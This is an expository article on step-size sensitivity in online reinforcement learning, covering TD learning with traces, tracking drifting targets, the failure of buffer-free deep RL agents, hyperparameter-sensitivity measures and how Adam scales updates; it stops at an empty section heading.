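# Step-size sensitivity and non-stationarity in online reinforcement learning, and what adaptive step-sizes do about them

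## What a step-size does when the target keeps moving

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. Most agents store what they have learned in a long list of numbers called weights, which they change a little after each experience. The step-size, written α, scales each change. Many researchers call it the learning rate, but Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, prefer "step-size" because a larger value does not necessarily mean faster learning.

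Choosing the step-size α is difficult throughout machine learning, but it is harder in reinforcement learning, because a value that works early in training may fail later, and a value that works on one task may fail on the next. It is hardest for online agents, also called streaming agents, which learn from each experience as it arrives and then discard it. Many modern methods avoid this setting by training on batches drawn from a replay buffer, a store of past experiences, or by running many copies of the agent in parallel. Young, Wang and Taylor (2018), in *Metatrace Actor-Critic*, describe both techniques as ways of making the problem resemble ordinary supervised learning, where the examples and their correct answers stay fixed. Deep networks that learn from the stream without these techniques are prone to collapse.

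Since the early 1990s, researchers have built methods that adjust α during learning. The hard question for each is whether it removes the need for tuning or moves it to another parameter.

### The online learner

At each time step t the agent observes a state S, takes an action A, receives a reward R and arrives in a next state S′. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. What it tries to maximize is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

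$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy, and a value function gives an estimated value, v̂(s), for every state s.

Mountain car, a standard test problem, illustrates this. An underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In the version that Young and colleagues used, the reward is −1 on every step until the car reaches the top or 200 steps have passed. The state is the car's position and velocity, which are continuous, so no table can hold a separate value for each state. The usual approach is to describe each state by a list of features x(s) and predict its value as a weighted sum, v̂(s) = w·x(s). Young and colleagues used tile coding, which lays several grids over the space of positions and velocities, each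 slightly offset from the others. Each cell has a feature that is 1 when the car's state falls in that cell and 0 otherwise. With 16 grids of 10 by 10 cells, there are 1,600 features, of which exactly 16 are active at any moment, one per grid.

An agent that learns online cannot wait to see the full return before it corrects a prediction. It uses the next prediction as a stand-in for everything that has not happened yet, and the mismatch is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

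$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\,\hat v(S_{t+1}) - \hat v(S_t)$$

Bootstrapping means using one's own estimate as part of the target. The simplest learning rule, TD(0), adds αδx(S) to the weights, which moves the prediction for the state just left toward the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state.

TD(0) corrects only one state per step, though the states before it also led to the surprise. The eligibility trace, z, spreads the correction. It is a second list of numbers, as long as the weights, holding a decaying sum of recent gradients (for a linear predictor the gradient is just the feature vector). Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, give the resulting algorithm, TD(λ), as two updates per step:

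$$z_t = \gamma\lambda\, z_{t-1} + \nabla \hat v(S_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha\,\delta_t\, z_t$$

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the trace fades. At λ = 0 the rule reduces to TD(0). At λ = 1 credit falls only by the discount factor at each step, and the method behaves much like one that waits for the actual return. On mountain car, Young and colleagues set γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8, so each step multiplies the old trace by γλ = 0.792, and a state the car passed ten steps ago receives about a tenth as much credit as the current one.

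Predicting values does not yet choose actions. An actor-critic agent has two learning parts: a critic, which is the value function above, and an actor, which is a policy with adjustable weights that gives each possible action a probability. The critic's TD error trains both. If δ is positive, things went better than predicted, and the update makes the recent actions more likely; if it is negative, less likely. Young and colleagues write the whole agent with a single set of weights and a single trace:

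$$z \leftarrow \gamma\lambda z + \nabla\left[\hat v(S) + \tfrac12 \log \pi(A|S)\right], \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\, z$$

Sutton and Barto keep separate traces for actor and critic and give each its own step-size, which leaves two numbers to choose.

### How much of the error one update removes

The raw value of α means little until one knows the size of the features it multiplies. Take a linear predictor with a fixed target y for some input x. The error is δ = y − w·x, and the update adds αδx to the weights. The prediction for that same input is now

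$$(w + \alpha\delta x)\cdot x = w\cdot x + \alpha\,\|x\|^2\,\delta$$

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features. The prediction has moved by α‖x‖² times the error, and the error that remains is (1 − α‖x‖²)δ. The factor α‖x‖² is the effective step-size, the fraction of the current error that one update removes.

With 16 active binary features, ‖x‖² is 16. Suppose the prediction is 8 too low. At α = 1/32 the effective step-size α‖x‖² is 0.5, and repeated updates on the same input shrink the error from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. At α = 1/16 the first update removes the error, which Sutton and Barto call one-trial learning. Between 1/16 and 1/8 each update overshoots the target, but the error still shrinks and the prediction converges. At 1/8 the error alternates between 8 and −8 indefinitely. With any larger α the error grows, and at 3/16 it goes from 8 to −16 to 32 to −64.

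Removing the whole error at once is stable but seldom wise. Targets are noisy, and many states share the same weights, so a complete correction for one state spoils the predictions for its neighbours. Sutton and Barto suggest setting α = 1/(τ E[‖x‖²]) so that learning takes about τ encounters with similar inputs, where E[‖x‖²] is the average squared length of the feature vector. For ten encounters and 16 tiles, α is 1/160. They add that the rule works best when feature vectors do not differ much in length, which tile coding guarantees but a neural network does not.

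With traces, as Young and colleagues show, a state's prediction moves by the same fraction α‖x‖² of the distance to its target, but it does so in steps, one for each later TD error, and each step also moves the predictions of several earlier states. If the car lingers where the same tiles stay active, the trace on those tiles builds up, and with a fading factor of 0.792 it approaches 4.8 instead of 1. Kearney, Veeriah and colleagues (2018), in *TIDBD*, identify this build-up as a source of instability. On a random-walk problem with 19 states, Sutton and Barto compared TD(λ) with an algorithm that waits until the end of each episode and then updates toward the full λ-weighted return. The two performed almost identically at or below the best α. Above it, the waiting algorithm got slightly worse and TD(λ) got much worse.

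Overshooting has no agreed definition for the actor, because a policy has no target value to overshoot. Young and colleagues instead treat the combined actor and critic as if it were a pure predictor, a heuristic they describe as conservative.

Bootstrapping adds a further limit on α. Proofs that TD learning converges from a stream of correlated experiences usually require α to shrink in proportion to the mixing time, roughly how long the starting state continues to influence later states. *A Simple Finite-Time Analysis of TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) notes that this requirement appears in every comparable analysis that does not force the weights back into a bounded region. Experiments in *A Robust $\widetilde{\mathcal{O}}(1/\sqrt{T})$ Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) suggest that the limit is not just an artefact of the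 proofs. On a synthetic problem, the weights of TD(0) blew up within finite time when the step-sizes were too large. The exact threshold in the theory is not meant to predict when this happens.

### Tracking a target that drifts

So far the only argument for a small α has been noise. If noise were the only problem, it would be best to start with a large step-size and shrink it. A step-size of 1/n at the nth observation gives the plain average of everything seen so far, which converges to the true mean. The classical conditions for convergence require this kind of decay. The step-sizes must add up to infinity, so that learning can overcome any starting point, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that the fluctuations die out.

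A moving target breaks the plan. Let the quantity to be predicted follow a random walk, changing at each step by a random amount with variance q, and let the learner see it through noise of variance r. The learner keeps one estimate and moves it a fraction α toward each new observation. Write e for the gap between the true target and the estimate just before an observation arrives. One step later the gap is

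$$e' = (1-\alpha)\,e - \alpha\cdot\text{noise} + \text{drift}$$

The three terms are independent, so their variances add. Once the process has settled, the squared error P is the same before and after, which gives P = (1−α)²P + α²r + q, and therefore

$$P = \frac{\alpha^2 r + q}{\alpha(2-\alpha)}$$

A larger α lets in more noise, and a smaller α lets the drift pile up. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best constant step-size, the solution of

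$$\frac{\alpha^2}{1-\alpha} = \frac{q}{r}$$

The best α depends only on the ratio of drift to noise. Degris and colleagues use the same problem with r = 1 and give the closed-form solution, which they credit to a 1981 paper by Richard Sutton. The best α is about 0.095 when drift is slow (q = 0.01) and about 0.62 when it is fast (q = 1). The table gives the steady squared error for each of these step-sizes on both problems.

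| | slow drift (q = 0.01) | fast drift (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.095 | 0.11 | 5.6 |
| α = 0.62 | 0.46 | 1.6 |

Using the best step-size for one problem on the other multiplies the error by three and a half in one case and by more than four in the other, because each step-size is wrong for the other problem's rate of change. Both settings are stable, since the single feature is always 1 and the effective step-sizes are well below 1.

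The decaying step-size does far worse than either. With α = 1/n the estimate is the average of the target's whole history, and its squared error grows roughly as qn/3. Even with slow drift, the squared error reaches about 33 after 10,000 steps, against 0.11 for the constant 0.095. A constant α avoids this growth because old observations fade from the estimate, with one made k steps ago carrying weight α(1−α)^k. Sutton and Barto point out that such an estimate never fully converges, and that this is desirable in a changing environment. When the target is fixed, however, a constant α leaves some error. For linear TD(0) with a fixed policy, *A Simple Finite-Time Analysis* proves that a constant α brings the weights exponentially fast into a ball around the solution, with a radius proportional to α, where they keep fluctuating.

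In real problems q and r are seldom known, and one problem may contain several values of each. Ryzhov, Frazier and Powell (2018), in *A New Optimal Stepsize For Approximate Dynamic Programming*, mention an inventory of spare parts in which a popular part stays in stock for a few days and a rare one for hundreds. A small constant step-size works very poorly for the rare part, and a large one fails to damp the noise for the popular part.

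The drift can also change while the learner is running. Degris and colleagues simulated this for a million steps, drawing a new standard deviation for the drift, between 0 and 3, every 50,000 steps. By the formula, the best α then varies between 0 and about 0.91. RMSProp, a common method that divides each update by a running average of the gradient's size, moved α the wrong way. Faster drift produces larger errors and therefore larger gradients, so RMSProp divides by more and the step-size falls when it should rise. IDBD, a method from 1992 that learns its step-sizes, followed the best value closely.

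In this toy example, only the drift varies. If the observation noise had grown instead, the errors would also have grown, and shrinking α would have been correct. We can distinguish the two cases by the signs of successive errors, but not by the size of the errors. When α is too small for the drift, successive errors tend to have the same sign because the estimate keeps lagging on one side of the target, and when α is too large, they tend to alternate in sign.

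### Why the target moves even in a fixed task

Non-stationarity is change over time in what the learner should predict or do, or in the data or features it learns from. It has four sources in reinforcement learning, and only one requires the environment to change.

The most obvious reason a target moves is that the environment changes. When a robot's joint wears or the floor becomes slippery, its old predictions are no longer accurate.

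The target also moves when the policy changes. A value function describes what happens under a particular way of behaving, and an agent that is learning to act keeps changing its behaviour. In mountain car with γ = 0.99, a policy that never gets out of the valley earns −1 on each of the 200 steps, so the value of the starting state is about −87. Once the car can reach the top in 100 steps, the correct value of the same state is about −63, although the environment hasn't changed. *Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* points out that interleaving learning with control moves the value function even in a stationary environment, and concludes that tracking the solution is preferable to converging on it.

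A new policy also takes the agent to different states, which matters whenever the predictor has too few weights to be accurate in every state. The best weights for the states the agent visits now are then not the best for the states it visits later. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, showed on a small constructed problem that a learner that keeps tracking can beat any algorithm that converges, even though the problem never changes. They made the same point on a larger problem, temporal-difference learning applied to Go.

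Bootstrapping moves the target even when the policy is also frozen. Ryzhov and colleagues show this with one state, one action, and a reward c on every step. The true value is c/(1−γ), which is 10 for c = 1 and γ = 0.9. The learner starts from an estimate of 0, so its first target, the reward plus the discounted estimate, is 1. As the estimate rises, the target climbs from 1 towards 10, although the environment never changes. A step-size of 1/n does badly here because it gives the early targets, which are far too low, the same weight as later ones. Ryzhov and colleagues calculate that for γ above 0.9, getting within 1% of the true value takes at least 10¹⁹ updates. With α fixed at 1, it takes 44 updates at γ = 0.9. If the rewards are noisy and γ is 0, so that there is no bootstrapping, their analysis finds that 1/n is optimal instead. Kearney and colleagues conclude that TD learning always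 involves some non-stationarity, so a method that adapts step-sizes for it should be able to raise them as well as lower them, which several earlier methods could not do.

Finally, feature drift occurs in neural networks but not in tile coding, where a given position and velocity always switch on the same 16 tiles. A network's last layer also computes a weighted sum of features, but the earlier layers produce those features, and their weights change with every update. The same state therefore produces different features over time, and last-layer weights that were right for the old features are wrong for the new ones. This happens in any network that is still learning, on any task. Young and colleagues add that features may change at different rates and differ in usefulness, so they argue for giving each weight its own step-size, large for features that are useful and changing fast, and small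 for those that are stable or irrelevant.

Drifting features also change the effect of a given α. If the feature vector of some state doubles in length, ‖x‖² quadruples. With α = 1/32 and ‖x‖² = 16, the effective step-size α‖x‖² is 1/2, and each update removes half of the error. If ‖x‖² then grows to 64, the effective step-size becomes 2, and each update reverses the sign of the error without shrinking it. For the network as a whole, the corresponding quantity is α times the squared length of the gradient, but this holds only to first order because the prediction is no longer linear in the weights.

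### Two families of remedy

One family of methods learns the step-size α. It computes the meta-gradient, which is the derivative of the learner's error with respect to α through the effect of past updates on the weights, and nudges α in the direction that would have reduced the error. The other family normalizes or bounds each update, either by dividing it by some measure of its size or by shrinking it whenever the effective step-size would exceed 1.

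Young and colleagues combine learning α with bounding. Learning α still requires choosing an initial step-size and a meta-step-size, μ, which scales the changes to α. *Swift-Sarsa* (2025) tests a recent method of this kind, which chooses actions with a linear predictor. The method's performance depended on both values, and additional step-size decay helped when the initial step-sizes were too large. Bounding requires choosing which quantity to bound, and a cap at 1 prevents overshooting but doesn't determine whether the right fraction is 0.095 or 0.62.

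## Deep networks trained on one experience at a time

With tile coding, one can calculate in advance which step-sizes overshoot, but this isn't guaranteed to be possible with a deep network, because its features drift and a single update can change every weight.

Deep reinforcement learning became popular by avoiding this difficulty. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from the screen image by training on random batches of past experience stored in a replay buffer. They warned that without the buffer, learning "could get stuck in a poor local minimum, or even diverge catastrophically". In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) quote this warning as an early hint of the "stream barrier", their term for the failure of deep reinforcement learning algorithms to learn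 stably from a live stream without stored experience, even after tuning. In a September 2026 revision, they measured how common the failure is.

### Five algorithms without a buffer

Elsayed and colleagues took three standard algorithms that depend on stored experience. DQN learns action values, where an action's value is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. Its targets come from a target network, an older copy of the network that is refreshed only occasionally. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is an actor-critic with a bonus for keeping its actions varied and a replay buffer of up to a million transitions (each a state, action, reward and next state). Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an actor-critic that collects a stretch of recent experience, here 2,048 steps, trains on it in batches and then discards it.

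Elsayed and colleagues adapted these algorithms to streaming by cutting each buffer to a single transition. The resulting agents, DQN1, SAC1 and PPO1, keep most other components of the original algorithms. DQN1 still has a target network and clips every reward to −1, 0 or 1, and PPO1 still normalizes its observations and rewards.

Because the cut could severely impair algorithms designed for batches, the experiment also includes two older algorithms designed for streams, Q-learning and the incremental actor-critic (IAC), each with a deep network in place of a linear predictor. Both use plain gradient descent without normalization, and only IAC uses eligibility traces.

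DQN1 and Q-learning played 58 Atari games for 200 million frames each, which is 50 million decisions per game because each action lasts four frames. SAC1, PPO1 and IAC trained for 5 million steps on each of 50 continuous-control tasks, in which the agent moves the joints of a simulated body such as a cheetah, a humanoid or a robot arm.

Elsayed and colleagues tried 30 settings per algorithm, where a setting is one combination of hyperparameters, the values chosen before training starts. One or two of the settings were standard defaults and the rest were random. The random step-sizes ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ for DQN1, Q-learning and IAC, and from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ for PPO1 and SAC1. The searches for DQN1, PPO1 and SAC1 also varied the internal parameters of their optimizer, Adam, and one parameter particular to each algorithm. IAC's search varied its two step-sizes and the trace parameter λ.

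Each setting was run three times on every task for 12.5 million frames or 2 million steps, about 24,000 tuning runs in all. A run's score was its average return over the last tenth of the run, and a setting was disqualified on a task if any of its runs there diverged. The best setting for each task was then run 30 times at full length.

Returns in different games are not comparable, so Elsayed and colleagues rescaled them. If R is the method's average return on a task, the normalized score is

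$$z = \frac{\max(0,\; R - R_{\text{random}})}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where R_random is the return of an agent that acts at random and R_best is the highest average return that any method or buffer size achieved on that task. If random play earns 100 points and the best method earns 1,100, a method that earns 350 scores 0.25. Diverged runs count as random play. The final figure for each algorithm is the median over all games or all control tasks.

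| | Median normalized score |
|---|---|
| **58 Atari games** | |
| DQN1 | below 0.001 |
| Q-learning | 0.148 |
| DQN with a million stored transitions | 0.662 |
| **50 control tasks** | |
| IAC | 0.003 |
| SAC1 | 0.044 |
| PPO1 | 0.072 |
| the better of full SAC and full PPO on each task | 1.000 |

In this comparison, R_best also includes two of Elsayed and colleagues' own streaming algorithms, Stream-SARSA and Stream-RAC. The 1.000 in the last row means that SAC or PPO had the best score on at least half of the tasks, not necessarily on all of them.

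Four of the five streaming agents were close to random on the typical task. Q-learning did somewhat better, but still scored less than a quarter of what DQN did with its replay buffer. Q-learning also beat DQN1, even though DQN1 had Adam, a target network, clipped rewards and rescaled pixels. IAC mostly failed by diverging. Even with the best setting found for each task, some of its runs diverged on 35 of the 50 tasks.

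A search over 30 random settings can miss a small region of good ones. If good settings filled 5% of the search range, 30 draws would include at least one of them about 79% of the time. For the search to find none on half of the tasks, good settings would have to fill no more than about 2.3% of the range. The medians therefore don't rule out that most tasks have a tiny region of settings that work, but an algorithm is of little use if its users have to find a region that small.

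A more serious weakness is that the Atari tuning runs were only a sixteenth as long as the final runs. This favours step-sizes that produce fast early learning over smaller ones that would have been safer over 200 million frames. The barrier is also not absolute, since the online Metatrace agent of Young and colleagues learned in four of five Atari games in 2018.

### What the buffer hides

If a lack of stored experience causes the failure, restoring the storage should fix it. Elsayed and colleagues ran DQN and SAC with replay buffers of 1 to a million transitions, increasing tenfold each time, and PPO with 1 to 100,000 steps of experience per round of training. For all three, the median score was low with small buffers and higher with large ones, although it did not rise with every increase. A buffer of 100 transitions was not enough to make learning reliable.

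The networks and tasks are the same at both ends of the sweep, so neither can be the reason that the one-transition agents fail. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that large buffers and batches mask an instability in the learning rule. A step-size of 10⁻⁴ that works well when DQN trains on random batches from a million stored transitions may therefore be useless when the same network learns from one frame after another.

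The sweep gives less evidence about why storage helps, because the mechanism differs between algorithms even if the curves look similar. A larger replay buffer makes the samples in a batch less alike. PPO has no replay buffer, and collecting more steps before each round of training makes its policy change less often and on the basis of more data.

### Two meanings of robustness

An algorithm can be called robust in the lenient sense that a good setting can be found for each task, or in the strict sense that one setting works for all tasks. The medians in the table concern the lenient sense, because they use each streaming agent's best setting for each game or body. The strict sense matters more for an online agent. A robot that learns while it works gets only one attempt at learning its task, so nobody can run it 90 times beforehand to choose α.

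Elsayed and colleagues tested the strict sense with a measure they call coverage. A setting covers a task if its normalized score is at least 0.25, a quarter of the best improvement over random play. For each streaming algorithm, they used scores from the short tuning budgets to pick the one setting of the 30 that covered the most tasks. They compared these choices with Stream-Q and Stream-AC, which normalize their signals and limit the size of each update. Those two ran with one setting fixed in advance and covered most of the tasks.

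The comparison is fairly generous to the older algorithms, because the single setting used for each is the one that did best on the tasks being scored. Stream-AC's designers developed it on five of the 50 control tasks, so the other 45 were new. They chose Stream-Q's setting on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari-like games, before running it on any full Atari game. However, the threshold for covering a task is low, and coverage ignores how far a score is above or below it. A method that scores 0.26 on every task has full coverage, while one that scores 1.0 on half the tasks and 0.2 on the rest covers only half.

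### Measuring sensitivity

Researchers usually show how much a hyperparameter matters with a sensitivity curve, which plots performance against the hyperparameter's value. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains how to read one. Choosing a value is easy if the curve is nearly flat over a wide range and hard if performance changes a great deal within a narrow range. If the curve is still rising at the edge of the range, the experimenter has probably missed the best value.

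A sensitivity curve shows the effect of one hyperparameter on one task, but modern algorithms have many hyperparameters. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) count 3 for Q-learning, 16 for DQN, 22 for SAC and 24 for PPO, not including the shape of the network. Their method gives a single number for how much an algorithm's score depends on tuning it separately for each task.

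Performance in their method is the average return over the whole of training, so a setting that learns slowly loses points even if it ends well. They average it over many runs and rescale it on each task, so that 0 is the 5th percentile and 1 is the 95th percentile of everything observed on that task. Call the result Γ(h, e) for setting h on task e. With E tasks, the sensitivity is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\max_h \Gamma(h,e) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\Gamma(h,e)$$

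The left-hand term is the score with the best setting for each task, and the right-hand term is the score with the single setting that does best on average. Sensitivity Φ is how much the algorithm's score drops when it uses one setting for every task.

The two scores can rank algorithms differently, as in this example table. All the scores in it are invented, and the only hyperparameter is the step-size.

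| Invented scores | Task 1, α = 0.0001 | Task 1, α = 0.001 | Task 2, α = 0.0001 | Task 2, α = 0.001 | Tuned per task | One setting | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Method B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Method C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

When the step-size is tuned separately for each task, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.80. When α = 0.0001 on both tasks, which is the better single choice for either method, B scores 0.75 and A scores 0.60. A paper that tuned both methods on every task would report A as an improvement over B.

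Method C has a sensitivity of zero because it fails everywhere. The algorithms behind the stream barrier are much like it, because an agent that plays at random whatever its step-size is perfectly insensitive to its step-size. The sensitivity Φ therefore means little without the tuned score, and Adkins and colleagues recommend plotting the two against each other.

They tried the method on PPO and six variants of it, each of which rescales some signal inside the algorithm. Three rescale the advantage, the critic's estimate of how much better an action was than the average action in that state. One of these subtracts the mean of the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. The other two divide by the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, and one of them sets a lower limit on the divisor. Two more variants rescale the observations. The last compresses the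 critic's targets with a logarithm, so a target of 1,000 becomes about 6.9.

One argument for these variants was that they would make tuning easier. If rewards are a hundred times larger in one task than in another, the gradients also differ in size, so the same α has very different effects. Rescaling should let one step-size work for both tasks.

To test this, Adkins and colleagues varied the actor's step-size, the critic's step-size, the λ of the returns and the weight of a bonus for varied actions. They tried five values of each, giving 625 settings, and ran every setting 200 times for 3 million steps on each of five simulated bodies. Across seven algorithms, this came to more than 4.3 million runs and took about four and a half years of GPU time.

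None of the six variants both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. All three ways of rescaling the advantage raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity. Compressing the critic's targets lowered the tuned score and may have raised the sensitivity slightly, though Adkins and colleagues note that rewards on these five tasks may not vary enough in size for it to help. Normalizing observations may have reduced the sensitivity a little, but the uncertainty was too large to tell.

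Since the sensitivity Φ is the tuned score minus the one-setting score, a variant gains with one setting only if its tuned score rises by more than its sensitivity does. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation met this condition. Neither version of dividing by the percentile spread did, so both improved on PPO without normalization only when tuned separately for each task, and did worse than it with the best single setting.

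A second measure, the effective hyperparameter dimensionality, is the number of hyperparameters that must be tuned per task to get 95% of the fully tuned score, with the others left at their best shared values. Adkins and colleagues also report which hyperparameters are most worth tuning. The most valuable was λ for plain PPO and the critic's step-size for both variants that use the percentile spread. Rescaling the advantage did not remove the need to choose a step-size and, if anything, made the choice of the critic's step-size more important.

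These measures depend on the choice of tasks, and someone could make an algorithm look insensitive by adding easy tasks on which every setting works. Dropping any one of the five bodies changed the numbers but mostly left the variants in the same position relative to plain PPO. A coarse grid of settings can also miss a sharp peak.

How diverged runs are handled is a bigger worry for online learning. Adkins and colleagues discarded any setting that diverged in more than a tenth of its runs, and for the rest they averaged only the runs that did not diverge. For PPO, which learns from batches, this mainly affected the edges of the grid. An agent like IAC fails mainly by diverging, so leaving out its diverged runs would greatly overstate its performance. It is safer to score those runs as random play, as Elsayed and colleagues did.

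### Later measurements

Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, applied the same measure to SAC, six variants with different critics, and PPO, in about 27,000 runs on 14 tasks. They argue for dividing Φ by the tuned score, because an absolute loss looks small for a method that never scored much. On the seven tasks with continuous actions, this relative sensitivity was 0.138 for their best variant, 0.175 for SAC and 0.379 for PPO. PPO with its best single setting therefore kept about 62% of its tuned score, while SAC kept about 82%. The search may explain part of this gap, since Kleuker and colleagues drew all settings from a region around one tuned for SAC. Even after this division, a method that fails everywhere has a sensitivity of zero.

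Kleuker and colleagues' other test is closer to what a practitioner faces. They chose the best shared setting on all tasks but one and tried it on the task they had left out, whereas Adkins and colleagues computed their one-setting score on the same tasks they used to choose the setting. On continuous tasks, the best variant kept about 75% of its peak score under this test, while PPO lost more than half of its own.

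The same experiment also compares training with and without a replay buffer. The best variant trains its critic on sequences of experience drawn from a replay buffer, while its counterpart learns from fresh experience gathered in many parallel copies of the environment. With 32-step sequences, the only length used both with and without replay, the replay version did better on both discrete-action and continuous-action tasks. But it also used larger batches and a different update schedule, and Kleuker and colleagues do not credit the gain to replay alone.

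*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that the step-size was the most influential hyperparameter for every algorithm across 54 Atari environments. Across 57 continuous-control environments, the results varied more from task to task. Some of the algorithms, such as CQL and BCQ, learn from recorded data, which is far from the streaming case. The paper measured influence by the rank correlation between a hyperparameter's value and the score. This correlation is close to zero when the best value lies in the middle of the range and performance falls off evenly on both sides, as it often does for step-sizes, so the measure probably understates the step-size's importance.

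Noise in tuning also distorts these comparisons. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025) tunes agents on one mini-game based on Agar.io and tests the same settings on others. PPO's performance often collapsed, while DQN's barely changed. SAC sometimes did better with settings from another mini-game than with those tuned on the mini-game being tested, which means tuning had missed the best settings in those cases. The tuning used only three runs per setting, too few for an accurate estimate, and the top-scoring setting in a noisy search is often just lucky. Elsayed and colleagues also used three runs per setting, so some of their streaming agents probably did their long runs with a setting that was not the best of the 30. That could have lowered their scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain medians near zero.

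### Three causes that the experiments leave entangled

When the buffer is cut to one transition, updates lose the averaging that a batch provides, consecutive updates come from nearly identical situations, and a step-size suited to batches may be wrong for single samples. The experiments so far have not separated these effects.

Averaging is the easiest to quantify. Suppose the gradient from one sample has variance σ², and any two samples in a batch of B have correlation ρ. The variance of the batch average is

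$$\frac{\sigma^2}{B}\,\bigl(1 + (B-1)\rho\bigr)$$

Random draws from a buffer of a million transitions are almost independent, so their correlation ρ is near zero and a batch of 32 has about 3% of the variance of a single sample. If the samples come from consecutive moments and ρ is 0.5, the batch has 52% of that variance, and at 0.9 it has 90%. A hundred transitions of an Atari game cover about seven seconds of play. A batch from a buffer that small averages over mostly similar samples, which may be why small buffers helped so little.

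Correlation also does harm that averaging within the batch cannot repair. A network that spends a thousand updates in one room of a game gets worse at predicting the others, because all rooms share its weights. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Squeezing More from the Stream* when they gave streaming agents the extra task of predicting their own future internal representations, which made training unstable when added in the ordinary way. They removed from each of the task's gradients the part that points in the same direction as a running average of earlier ones, so that a long run of similar samples could not keep pushing the weights the same way. This is evidence that correlation matters for the extra task, but only indirect evidence about the TD updates, which they did not change.

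A smaller step-size can make up for the averaging lost by not using batches, at least when samples are independent and the updates are plain gradient descent. If the weights barely move between updates, 32 single updates with step-size α/32 add up to roughly the same change as one batch update with α. But the agent needs 32 new experiences to do this, while a replay agent uses 32 old ones and can use each of them again later. Elsayed and colleagues searched step-sizes down to a thousandth of DQN1's default of 10⁻⁴. With only 12.5 million frames of tuning, though, the search would have favored a step-size that made a little progress early over one that needed far more experience to perform well.

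The searches also covered only constant step-sizes or, for PPO1, step-sizes that shrink on a fixed schedule. If the gradient's length varies widely within a game, so does the effective step-size, and perhaps no constant α is both safe in one part of the game and useful in another. That could explain why all 30 settings failed, but they would also be expected to fail if correlated data were the whole problem and no step-size rule could help.

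Separating the causes would take experiments that change one thing at a time. An agent could train on a single random transition from a large buffer, which decorrelates the data without averaging over a batch. Training on the last 32 steps would add averaging, but the data would be correlated. Running many copies of the environment in parallel gives both averaging and decorrelated data without storing anything for reuse. Each setup would need its own step-size search, because the best value is likely to differ between them.

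Nilaksh and colleagues come closest to isolating the optimizer's effect. One of their baselines is a streaming DQN that normalizes inputs, rewards and layers as Stream-Q does, but replaces Stream-Q's limit on update size with plain gradient descent and a target network. It learned well enough for the extra task to improve it on most Atari games. This suggests that some of the benefit people might credit to a cleverer step-size comes from normalization.

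DQN1, SAC1 and PPO1 all use Adam, which, like RMSProp, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. The number that multiplies the gradient therefore depends on past gradients as well as on the α in the search ranges, and in streaming learning, gradients can change in size from one moment to the next.

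## Adam when the scale of gradients changes

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, is the most widely used optimizer in deep learning. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. For each weight, Adam keeps two running averages. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight at update number t, the rule is

$$m \leftarrow m + (1-\beta_1)(g - m), \qquad v \leftarrow v + (1-\beta_2)(g^2 - v)$$

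$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\frac{m/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v/(1-\beta_2^t)}+\epsilon}$$

The average m smooths the gradient, and v tracks its squared size. With the usual decay rates, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and v the last thousand. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The two factors that contain t correct for both averages starting at zero. After one update, m is only 0.1g and v is only 0.001g², and the correction restores them to g and g². RMSProp also divides by the square root of v but uses the raw gradient in the numerator instead of m.

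### Why dividing by the gradient's size does not find a step-size

When a weight's gradient stays constant, the numerator and denominator of Adam's update have the same magnitude, so the weight moves by α per update, however large the gradient is. This makes Adam convenient, since one α gives updates of similar size in networks whose gradients differ a thousandfold. But the right update size depends on how wrong the prediction is, and the division removes that information.

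With 16 active tiles and α = 0.01, Adam's first update to the mountain-car predictor moves each active weight by 0.01, so the prediction moves by 0.16. If the prediction was 8 too low, the update removes 2% of the error. If it was 0.08 too low, the same update overshoots by as much as the original error. Plain gradient descent (SGD) would remove the same fraction of the error in both cases. Multiplying every reward by 100 likewise leaves Adam's updates unchanged, although the weights then have to move 100 times as far.

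Adam responds to the signs of successive gradients. When the signs alternate, the gradients cancel in the numerator and the update shrinks. When they agree, which indicates that α is too small for the drift, the update grows only to about α, apart from temporary overshoots. A weight will therefore never catch up with a target that moves steadily by more than α per step, so someone still has to choose α.

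### A tenfold jump

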